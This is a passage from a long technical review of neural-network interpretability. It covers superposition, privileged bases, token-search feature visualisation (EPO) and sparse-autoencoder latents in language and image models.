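A network also can't have an exact read-out for every feature when it has more features than neurons. Two features in two neurons are not in superposition, because there are no more features than neurons. If we add a third feature, c = (0, 1), the read-out for a gives 0.833 for c alone and 1.833 for a and c together. To isolate a, the read-out would have to be at right angles to both b and c, and in two dimensions only (0, 0) is. In general, exact read-outs for all n features would recover n independent numbers from only m, which is impossible when n is larger than m. Elhage and colleagues base their definition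 on this, saying that a set of directions is in superposition if the matrix WᵀW has no inverse.

The network does not need exact read-outs. For instance, it can subtract 0.28 from the projection on a and apply a ReLU, which gives 0.72 for a alone and 0 for b alone. This works as long as a and b rarely occur together. But when both are present the result is 1, higher than for a alone, so the optimised input is still a mixture.

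Feature visualisation conflicts with a basic condition of superposition. Superposition works because certain features seldom occur in the same input, but the optimiser can combine them whenever this raises the activation. The overlaps in a large layer may be much smaller than 0.28, but there are many more of them. If the other features each overlap with the target by 0.05, twenty of them together contribute as much as the target.

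Some features can't occur together, which limits the damage. If no input contains both a and b, the optimiser can produce only one of them. A penalty on unnatural inputs also helps, because a text that combines many unrelated subjects is improbable.

### Whether the axes mean anything

A layer can have enough neurons to give each feature its own and still spread every feature over several. For example, two features in a two-neuron layer could have the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, but both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron. Whether training favours aligning features with the axes depends on the part of the network.

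If something in the architecture makes the axes special, researchers say that the layer has a privileged basis. The residual stream, in theory, does not, because one can rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights without changing the model's behaviour, as explained earlier. In the feed-forward block this works as follows. Let R be a rotation matrix. Replace the residual stream x by xR, the feed-forward block's W_in by RᵀW_in, and its W_out by W_out R. Since

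(xR)(RᵀW_in) = x W_in,

every neuron in the block has the same activation as before, and the block's output arrives already rotated. Feature visualisation of a single coordinate of the residual stream would therefore be no more informative than that of a random direction.

The non-linear function in the feed-forward block rules out this kind of rotation. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on the axes, so the feed-forward neurons have a privileged basis.

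A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't force them to. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy model a ReLU in the compressed layer, with ten features and five neurons, many neurons each represented a single feature when features were common, but more neurons represented several as features became rarer. The ReLU served no purpose in that task, so the team also trained a network to compute the absolute value of 100 features. Computing this exactly for one feature takes two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the network had only 40. With sparse data, it still computed useful approximations for more features than it had neurons.

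At moderate sparsity, some of these neurons had one strong weight for a primary feature and weaker weights for others. Such a neuron's highest activations nearly always involve the primary feature, while its lower activations involve a mixture. Elhage and colleagues note that neurons in language models often look like this too. A search for the top dataset examples would probably show only the primary feature, whereas an optimiser would add the other features wherever they raise the activation.

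### Coordinates that should not stand out

Real residual streams depart from the theory in that a few of their coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a language model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer ever exceeded 6 in absolute value.

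They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. If every feature had a random direction, the coordinates of the stream would follow a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, and fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the activations at random.

But the trained model doesn't need these special coordinates. When the researchers made a small change to its normalisation and then rotated the entire model, its loss was almost unchanged. They also trained models with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3. By elimination, the researchers suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam scales the update to each weight by that weight's history of gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes,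 unlike those of plain gradient descent.

Two later experiments support this. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained versions of GPT-2 and got a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with gradient descent. Their gradient-descent model was also the worst at predicting text, which might have explained the difference. Caples and Neuhaus avoided this problem by training with gradient descent for about 16 times as many steps, until the losses matched.

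Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates are extreme whatever the text, and suggest that the extreme values are a by-product of training and don't correspond to any feature of the input. When they changed the optimiser to work in rotated axes and modified the attention calculation, the kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss of performance. However, Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features line up with the extreme coordinates, so it is still unclear whether those coordinates are meaningful.

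The distinction between the residual stream and the feed-forward neurons fits earlier results. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that coordinates of BERT's final output were no more meaningful than random directions. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from feed-forward neurons were as sparse as circuits built from a sparse autoencoder's latents.

Further evidence comes from transcoders, which replace a feed-forward block with a wider one in which few units are active at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of the learned units match the block's own neurons, and that the units that change between training runs are mostly those that don't. But it also reports that learned units score higher than neurons on standard tests of interpretability, so neurons are not the clearest units available, even though they form a privileged basis.

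### Image networks have the same problem

The argument for superposition also applies to image networks, which have a limited number of neurons and many rare things to recognise, such as particular breeds of dog. GoogLeNet has a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, as we would expect if features share neurons. Zhou and colleagues cite superposition as a reason for working with learned features of the vision model DINOv3 instead of its neurons.

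The noise in unregularised images may be another symptom of superposition. In the toy model, superposition makes the output for one feature depend slightly on many others, so adjusting all of them a little can change that output. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to such adversarial changes. Activation maximisation exploits the same small dependencies. This would fit the finding that networks which resist adversarial examples give cleaner visualisations, although adversarial examples have other possible explanations.

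Image and language networks therefore differ in degree, and there is little evidence of how much. Elhage and colleagues write that many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 clearly correspond to features, while in large language models this seems rare. This is their impression from studying both, and they give no figures. Published scores can't settle the matter either, because the tests on image networks measured how well people predict activations from pictures, while the main test on GPT-2 XL measured how well GPT-4 predicts them from a written description.

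The toy model does offer a reason to expect image classifiers and language models to differ. It predicts dedicated neurons for common, important features and superposition for rare ones. Edges and curves appear in almost every photograph, whereas most names, phrases and technical subjects appear in very few texts. By this reasoning, the early layers of an image network should have the clearest neurons, and its late layers, which distinguish hundreds of classes, should look more like a language model. Consistent with this, unit 55, the neuron for cats, foxes and cars, is in mixed4e, a fairly late layer.

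### Features that need more than one direction

So far, each feature has been a single direction, and its strength a single number. Some features need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models arrange the months of the year and the days of the week each in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

Feature visualisation would give a correct but incomplete answer here. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around a circle, the activation along a direction pointing at January would be 1 for January, 0.87 for December and February, and 0.5 for November and March. The optimiser would return "January", and the researcher might well conclude that the unit detects January. They would discover the circle only by trying many directions in the same plane or by looking at weaker activations.

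The original toy model doesn't explain why months should form a circle, since overlapping features should interfere with one another. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that overlap can be useful when features are correlated. They trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia, and the network had to compress this list and reconstruct it. The input to the ReLU for word i is

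‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i.

The sum in the middle is the interference, which is noise if the words are unrelated. But "December" often appears in the same passage as "Christmas", so an overlap between their directions makes the reconstruction of "Christmas" more accurate. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and when the network stores each month close to the months it appears with most often, the months form a circle.

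The words connected with the Beatles show how much a network can rely on the other words in a passage to reconstruct a word. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in real passages, explaining more than half of the variation in each. It could hardly reconstruct any of these words when that word was the only one in the input. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles". A negative bias and the ReLU kept the network from outputting "Beatles" for most similar passages without the word.

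Prieto and colleagues found more of this helpful overlap when the compression was severe or when training penalised large weights, which is common practice for language models. With enough room, the directions for the months moved towards right angles and the circle disappeared. This partly agrees with the original toy model, where correlated features were at right angles if there was room and close together if there was not. However, Elhage and colleagues studied only small groups of artificial features, which don't have the broad patterns of correlation found in text.

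If overlapping features tend to be related, an optimised text will contain fewer unrelated subjects, and a person is more likely to recognise the theme. But the same overlap would weaken the main argument for constructing an input, which is that everything in it contributes to the activation for a reason a researcher wants to know about. A text that maximised the "Beatles" direction would probably include the band members' surnames, and the researcher could not tell whether the direction stood for the band, its members or the word itself. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their network, which ignores word order and only reconstructs its input, is much simpler than a language model.

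A circle or other shape can also arise without any correlation when the network stores a quantity rather than the presence of something. Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to say where one American city lies relative to another, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no cities were correlated, but the network still learned a map. The researchers used some of the cities to find two directions that gave coordinates, and these directions explained 98% of the variation in the coordinates of the cities they had held back. The intact network was right 98% of the time. It was right 93% of the time with only those two directions left, and 22% of the time with them removed.

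Each direction in this map has a simple meaning and no superposition. But maximising the latitude direction would return the most northerly city on the list, and the researcher could easily mistake the direction for a detector of that city.

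## Can a search over tokens find what activates a neuron?

A search over tokens can find text that strongly activates a neuron, and the text is sometimes readable. The search is less reliable for working out what the neuron detects. Its results vary widely from run to run, and it also finds strongly activating text for random directions, which probably have no meaning.

### Making a shortlist with the gradient

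Methods that optimise embeddings or mixtures of words produce inputs that are not real text and are hard to convert back into it. A search can avoid this by using real tokens throughout and changing one at a time, but this takes a lot of computation. The language model Pythia-12B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 600,000 ways to change one token in a twelve-token text. Testing them all would take about 600,000 runs of the model for a single step.

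The gradient gives a cheap estimate of which changes are worth testing. As before, a token's embedding is its one-hot vector x times the embedding table M, so one backward pass gives ∂f/∂x, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The entry for token w is the dot product of its embedding e_w with ∂f/∂e, the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. If the current token is v, the estimated effect of replacing it with w is

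f(new text) − f(old text) ≈ (e_w − e_v) · ∂f/∂e.

The estimate would be exact if the activation changed linearly between the two embeddings. Computing it takes one backward pass, whereas the exact answer takes a forward pass for every possible swap (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021).

Real networks are not linear, so the search uses the estimate only to shortlist k tokens. It then runs the model on the text with each replacement and keeps the best one.

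The earlier toy example shows why the second step matters. The vocabulary was "cat", "dog" and "hat", with activation f = a + 1.2b + 2c + 8ab. If the search starts at "cat" (a = 1), the gradient is 1 for "cat", 9.2 for "dog" and 2 for "hat", so the estimated gain is 8.2 for switching to "dog" and 1 for "hat". The true gains are 0.2 and 1. With a shortlist of one token, the search moves to "dog" and gets stuck there, because the switch with the highest estimated gain is then back to "cat". With a shortlist of two, it also tests "hat" and chooses it immediately. The term 8ab led the search over mixtures to a blend that no text can produce, but here it only adds a weaker candidate to the shortlist.

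*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of search to find words that help a language model perform a task. Drawing up a shortlist of k candidates took about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass, and testing them took another k forward passes. For judging film reviews, the best words for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", placed after the review. With them, RoBERTa classified 91% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85% for a phrase the researchers wrote themselves. The search optimised well, but a reader would struggle to guess the task from the words it found.

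The shortlist's ranking is also only a rough guide to which replacements help. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found that helpful replacements were spread almost evenly over a shortlist of 1,024 tokens, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top-ranked tokens.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson and colleagues added a preference for fluent text and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation, or EPO. It was the state of the method in 2024. EPO maximises

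L_λ(t) = f(t) − λH(t),

where f(t) is the activation on text t and H(t) is the text's cross-entropy. The researchers used Pythia-12B both as the model under study and as the judge of fluency.

They had no rule for choosing λ in advance, because the best value differs from one neuron to another. EPO therefore uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, with each about twice the one before. A run goes like this:

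1. Start with eight texts of twelve random tokens.
2. For each text, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency term, and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text. In each copy, replace the token at one random position with a random token from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ, even if the same copy wins more than once.
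5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 iterations.
6. Every 30 iterations, restart: pick a value of λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keep the text that scores best at that value, and discard the rest.

Each search tests 76,800 texts and takes about 200 seconds on one GPU. Testing every neighbour of a single text would take almost eight times as many runs of the model.

The table shows how λ affects which texts the search keeps. The three texts come from a run on neuron 0 in layer 2, and the last three columns give L_λ.

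| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting | −0.05 | 3.7 | −0.4 | −3.8 | −37.5 |
| HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 4.71 | 6.3 | 4.1 | −1.6 | −58.4 |
| OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 6.71 | 12.0 | 5.5 | −5.3 | −112.9 |

The gibberish scores highest at λ = 0.1, the half-readable text at λ = 1 and the fluent text at λ = 10. Twelve-token pieces of the Pile, Pythia's training data, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6 as normal. This run found no text of average fluency that activated the neuron.

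The search uses restarts because it often gets stuck at a text that no single replacement improves. Discarding seven of the eight texts makes the set worse at first, but ten iterations later it is typically better at every level of fluency. The search can still get stuck after restarts. For example, if an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search never replaces both. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) later addressed this by having a language model propose larger changes during the search.

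### Targets with known and unknown meanings

Thompson and colleagues first tested EPO on a task where they knew the right answer. They searched for texts that would make Pythia predict a chosen word next, and excluded texts containing that word because the search otherwise often just repeated it. For "dog", one result was "canine not running is shown by 1. >The". For "grand", one was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", which presumably leads to "grand opening". In both cases, the target was the model's most likely next token. A person who didn't know the target might guess "dog" from "canine", but would be more likely to connect the other text with shops or Hawaii than with "grand".

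They then ran EPO once on each of six neurons in different layers, to get an unbiased view of its output. The most activating text with a cross-entropy below 4.6 was "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un" for the neuron in layer 12, and "wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m" for the one in layer 27. These look like scraps of real English, a clear improvement on earlier attempts with BERT. It is still hard to say what either neuron detects, and the researchers offer no descriptions.

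A single run can make a pattern look better supported than it is. All seven texts listed for the layer 12 neuron contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un". Each restart keeps only one text, and all later texts descend from it, so independent evidence requires separate runs from different random texts. Cardoso and colleagues also observe that EPO quickly converges on small variations of the same prompt.

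### A neuron for "example"

Thompson and colleagues did 60 separate runs for neuron 5 in layer 10. The texts that activated it most had an obvious theme. The neuron responded to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and "so if", to misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample", and to the Spanish word "ejemplo". The table gives the endings of six of the texts.

| End of the text | Activation | Cross-entropy |
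|---|---|---|
| Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| (so if | 6.52 | 4.95 |
| so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| example f.ie. | 7.43 | 8.02 |
| ejemplo | 7.64 | 9.66 |
| so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |

This is the best case up to 2024 for feature visualisation of a language-model neuron. The theme is easy to recognise and appears in both fluent and garbled texts. The misspellings and the Spanish word suggest that the neuron responds to more than one exact string. The researchers acknowledge that dataset examples could have led to many of the same conclusions.

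They think EPO's main advantage is that it finds odd combinations such as "example f.ie.", which would be almost impossible to find in real text. They think the neuron responds to several phrases, so a text with two of them activates it more than a text with one. The table supports this only weakly. The two texts ending in "so for example" differ by almost 3 in activation, so the earlier words matter a great deal, and the text with "example f.ie." activates the neuron hardly more than the weaker of those two. A cleaner test would change only the phrase.

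The highest activation reached also varied widely across the 60 runs, from 2.4 to 10.2. Counting only texts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. The neuron's theme holds only above an activation of about 5, and many unrelated texts produce activations up to that level. A researcher whose only run stopped at 2.4 would probably have seen a text that had nothing to do with examples, with no sign that other texts could activate the neuron more strongly.

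The obvious remedy is to repeat the search, but 60 runs take more than three hours of GPU time for one neuron. Even a single run for each of Pythia-12B's roughly 737,000 neurons would take one GPU more than four years. A dataset search takes a fixed amount of computation that researchers can share among thousands of neurons, so EPO makes most sense for studying only a few.

### A neuron with no clear theme

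Finding tokens that strongly activate a neuron doesn't always reveal what the neuron does. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, EPO produced higher activations than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6, but Thompson and colleagues could not work out the neuron's function.

They examined which tokens mattered in six of the optimised texts. For each position, they tried 32 replacement tokens and recorded how far the activation fell with the worst replacement and with the best. If even the best replacement causes a large fall, the exact token matters. The neuron depended heavily on the last few tokens. Words for components (such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem"), list numbers (such as "1:" and "2:") and the word "depending" stood out.

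The researchers call the behaviour "not easily decipherable", though one could invent a theme that covers all of these, perhaps technical documentation. The "example" neuron had a clear meaning at high activations and responded to a mixture only at lower ones, but this neuron responded to a mixture even at its highest activations, so a better optimiser would not have solved the problem.

### Comparison with real text

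For the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's texts with the 64 most activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. EPO's texts covered the same range of fluency and activation as the real examples and extended well beyond it. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is close to the average for real text, the neuron's activation was 1 to 1.5 higher on EPO's texts than on the real examples.

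EPO's advantage over the dataset search is real but may be smaller than it looks. Pythia's training data contains about 300 billion tokens, and the search covered less than 0.2% of it. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that a dataset search on another model kept improving each time they doubled the text (*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*). The comparison also pooled 60 runs of EPO on one neuron, and a typical single run would have done worse.

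### Random directions

EPO can maximise activation along any direction, so Thompson and colleagues also tried it on 350 random directions in the residual stream, 50 at each of seven layers. They scored each text by how strongly its normalised activations pointed along a given direction, and compared three ways of finding the highest-scoring text: trying 1,024 random prompts, searching 100 million tokens of the Pile, and running EPO.

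Some directions are easier to activate than others. To put them on one scale, the researchers expressed each result as

z = (a − μ) / σ,

where a is the activation along the direction and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the random prompts. If the random prompts followed a bell curve, the best of 1,024 would have a z of about 3.2.

With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached higher activations than the other two methods and far higher ones than the random prompts. Its results were good throughout the model, though lowest in the middle layers. To illustrate EPO's efficiency, Thompson and colleagues estimate that random sampling would take about a trillion draws to reach a z-score of 7.5. For a normal distribution, the figure is closer to 30 trillion.

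They present this as evidence that the optimiser works, which it is, but it also undermines the use of high activation as evidence that a unit means something. There is no reason to think that a random direction stands for a concept, yet the search raised its activation to levels that random prompts would almost never reach. Slight overlaps between the direction and many features would explain this. A researcher who finds a very high activation for an unfamiliar neuron this way therefore learns very little about the neuron.

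A plausible theme in the texts doesn't settle the matter either, because Bolukbasi and colleagues had already found that people see patterns in the top sentences for random directions about as often as in those for neurons. EPO's texts might be better or worse than real sentences in this respect. One could test this by mixing texts for neurons with texts for random directions and asking people to describe the theme without knowing which was which. Thompson and colleagues did not do this. They also reported neurons' activations without converting them to z, so their results can't show whether neurons are easier to activate than random directions.

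Testing a prediction that could fail would provide evidence about a neuron's label. The label "responds to phrases that introduce an example" implies that the neuron in layer 10 should activate on "for instance" but not in similar sentences without such a phrase. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating every description of a component as a hypothesis until someone has tested it in a similar way.

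EPO lost its advantage on random directions when Thompson and colleagues kept only texts with a cross-entropy below 6. The dataset search then did slightly better, although the two were broadly similar. This seems to conflict with the result for the "example" neuron, where EPO did better at a cross-entropy of 4. The 60 pooled runs may explain the difference, or the neuron may have been an easier target than a random direction.

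EPO's texts were about as fluent as the Pile only when their z was up to 3 below the maximum. This is a large loss, roughly equal to the gain from picking the best of a thousand random prompts.

### Extreme and typical inputs

EPO searches for text that activates a neuron as strongly as possible, but most of a neuron's activations in ordinary use are weaker. The label for the "example" neuron is correct for activations above 5, but someone who applied it to every activation would often be wrong. How often depends on how much ordinary text produces activations above and below 5, which Thompson and colleagues do not report.

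A neuron's meaning can also change gradually along its activation range. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations in several language models on texts sorted by subject. For Llama-3.2-3B, they used news stories about world affairs, sport, business, and science and technology. In the neurons most strongly associated with a subject, the activations for each subject formed a roughly bell-shaped curve, with limited overlap between the curves.

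For example, stories near the centre of one neuron's range were about microprocessors. Stories near the upper end were about the business side of technology, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the lower end moved towards sport and world affairs. Maximising this neuron's activation would probably produce text about business, although its usual subject is technology.

These neurons were coordinates of the layers' hidden states, and there is less reason to expect individual meanings from those than from feed-forward neurons. Technology and business news also overlap. But the ranges do seem to affect the model's behaviour. When Haider and colleagues suppressed only the activations in one subject's range, they disturbed the other subjects by up to 25 percentage points less than when they suppressed the whole neuron.

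Thompson and colleagues accept that their method can mislead when the most activating texts are not typical, and that the search may miss important kinds of text. They note that image researchers often look at dataset examples from several levels of activation, and suggest adding a diversity term like the one used for images. Separate runs already provide some variety because they get stuck in different places. The researchers would most like a version that finds texts that activate the same neuron through different earlier parts of the network. They also hope that EPO will work better on the latents of sparse autoencoders, each of which is supposed to have fewer meanings.

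The main defence of EPO is that unusual inputs are worth studying for their own sake. People give deployed models text that differs from the training data, sometimes deliberately, and a dataset search can't show how a neuron responds to text that isn't in the dataset. This is a good argument for using EPO on a neuron whose ordinary behaviour is already known. A researcher who knows that a neuron responds to "for example" can learn from its response to "exmaple". It is a weaker argument for starting with EPO on an unfamiliar neuron, because the researcher then has no way to tell whether an odd result is informative or an accident of the search.

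Later methods have outperformed EPO as an optimiser. Cardoso and colleagues' method produced higher activations than EPO on 79% of the latents they tested. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write activating text directly. It matched its targets better than EPO did, and EPO needed 280 times as much GPU time per target.

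## What can replace the neuron as the unit to explain?

The main alternative to the neuron is the latent, a direction that a sparse autoencoder learns from a layer's activations. In the published comparisons, people interpret latents and other learned directions more easily than neurons. But retraining the autoencoder often produces partly different latents, and the latents never account for all of a layer's activity. Researchers have also tried units from transcoders, directions found from labelled examples, and neurons in models trained to be easier to interpret.

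### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores features in superposition, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Researchers can record these sums and try to recover the directions from them. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces this approach to work by Olshausen and Field in 1996 and 1997, which represented natural signals as sparse combinations of a large set of basis patterns.

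A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a finished model, whose weights stay frozen. It has two parts. For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the activation of each latent i:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i).

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

x̂ = b₀ + Σ f_i d_i.

Training adjusts the vectors e_i and d_i and the constants b_i and b₀ to minimise the average of

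‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss when many latents are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) points out that the factor ‖d_i‖ stops the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking f_i and lengthening d_i. A newer variant, TopK, needs no penalty because it keeps only the k largest activations and sets the others to zero.

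For example, take the earlier layer with two neurons and three features, whose directions are a = (0.8, 0.6), b = (0.8, −0.6) and c = (0, 1). Suppose training has found these directions, b₀ is zero, and the encoder computes

f_i = ReLU(2.5 d_i · x − 1.5).

The table shows what happens when only the first feature is present, so that x = (0.8, 0.6).

| Latent | d_i · x | Before the ReLU | Activation |
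|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.28 | −0.8 | 0 |
| c | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons are active, but only one latent is, and the decoder reconstructs x exactly. The combination b + 1.2c also equals (0.8, 0.6), so the reconstruction error is zero for both answers. The first answer is better only because its penalty is λ, while the penalty for the second is 2.2λ.

The result is less accurate when features occur together. If a and b are both present, x is (1.6, 0), and each of their latents has an activation of 1.7 instead of 1. The right latents are active, but the reconstruction is too large, at (2.72, 0). The latent for a has a higher activation than when a is present alone, so maximising it would still favour inputs that mix the two features.

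A latent differs from a neuron and from an ordinary direction in the following ways.

| Unit | Origin | Activation | Number available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Part of the network | Output of the network's non-linear function | Fixed by the network |
| Direction | Any weighted combination of neurons | d · x, which is rarely exactly zero | Infinite |
| Latent | Learned by an autoencoder after the network is finished | ReLU(e · x + b), which is zero on most inputs | Chosen by the researcher |

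A latent also has two vectors. The encoder vector e determines when the latent is active, and the decoder vector d is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. They point the same way in the example, but training doesn't require this.

### Latents in a one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. In such a small model, a latent affects the output almost linearly, so its effect is easy to calculate. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

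One latent responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic's share was 98% for activations above 5 and 25% for the weakest. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The team searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic and found one example, for one neuron. Someone who studied only the neurons would probably not have discovered that the model distinguishes Arabic from other scripts.

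The autoencoder learns only from the layer's activations, without information about how they affect the model's output, so the output can serve as an independent check. Removing the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When the team fixed latents at high values, the model generated text that matched the latents' interpretations.

The team had picked these examples because they were easy to analyse, so they also compared a wider sample of latents with neurons. One of the researchers scored 162 units without knowing which were latents and which were neurons, using excerpts from the whole range of activation, not only the top. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis. The median for latents was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In another test, the language model Claude used a description of each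 unit to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is strong evidence for that model. The neurons were outputs of the non-linear function, so the comparison did not put them at a disadvantage by using arbitrary coordinates, as the experiments on BERT may have done. However, only one member of the team provided the human scores, and the comparison left out 460 latents that were almost never active.

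*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported similar results at about the same time. It describes a latent that was active only on apostrophes, and others that responded to apostrophes in particular contexts, such as "we'll" or "won't".

### Latents in a production model

Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

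The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team fed the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and this latent had the highest average activation in each language. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. Its responses across languages and images show that it does not just detect particular words.

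Another latent responded to errors in computer code. It was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero. When the team raised its activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they lowered it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

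Templeton and colleagues checked whether the autoencoder had simply rediscovered individual neurons by comparing a random subset of the latents with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activations from the descriptions. The predictions were significantly better for the latents.

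The labels fit strong activations better than weak ones. At low activations, the bridge latent also responded to other bridges and tourist attractions. The team had no good way to measure how often a latent stays inactive when its concept is present. Some interventions were also extreme. The model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the team set the latent to ten times its highest observed activation. This shows that the direction has the expected effect, but not how the model uses it at ordinary strengths.

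### Learned directions in image classifiers

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, asked whether people also find learned directions easier to interpret in image classifiers. They recruited 481 people and studied two convolutional networks. In place of a sparse autoencoder, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations A as

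A ≈ Z Dᵀ,

where neither Z nor D contains negative numbers. The columns of D are the learned directions, and Z records how strongly each direction is present in each image. The team preferred this method partly because it is more stable than training a sparse autoencoder.

For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on them. They kept the direction that was strongest in the most photographs. Participants took a version of Borowski and colleagues' two-photograph test, with one group of strongly activating reference photographs and one of weakly activating ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

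| Test | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50, similar subjects in both groups | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16, similar subjects in both groups | 77.1 | 81.5 |

The team matched the subjects to stop participants from answering by elimination, but thinks this only partly worked. Learned directions still had a significant advantage in all three tests. They also influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the team had not gained clarity by choosing unimportant directions.

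The choice of unit also affected whether one network looked more interpretable than the other. With learned directions, people did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but with neurons there was no significant difference. The learned directions in ResNet50 were spread over more neurons, which may be why it looked less interpretable when judged by its neurons.

Replacing neurons improved results by four to nine percentage points, which seems modest beside the difference that Bricken and colleagues found in a language model. The tests are too different to compare directly, but we would expect a modest gain if neurons in image classifiers were already fairly readable. The study learned each set of directions from photographs chosen for one neuron, so it doesn't show how people would do with a dictionary for a whole layer.

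Learning a dictionary doesn't guarantee clear units either, as Colin and colleagues found in six vision transformers. Latents tended to be most interpretable in the models where they were active in small, well-defined parts of the image.

### Latents that change from run to run

If a model has one true set of features and sparse autoencoders find it, two autoencoders trained on the same model should learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random initialisation. They matched the latents from two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

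The two runs shared 42% of their latents with a dictionary of about 33,000 latents on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% with one of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one run still had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. TopK autoencoders were less consistent than the older kind with a sparsity penalty.

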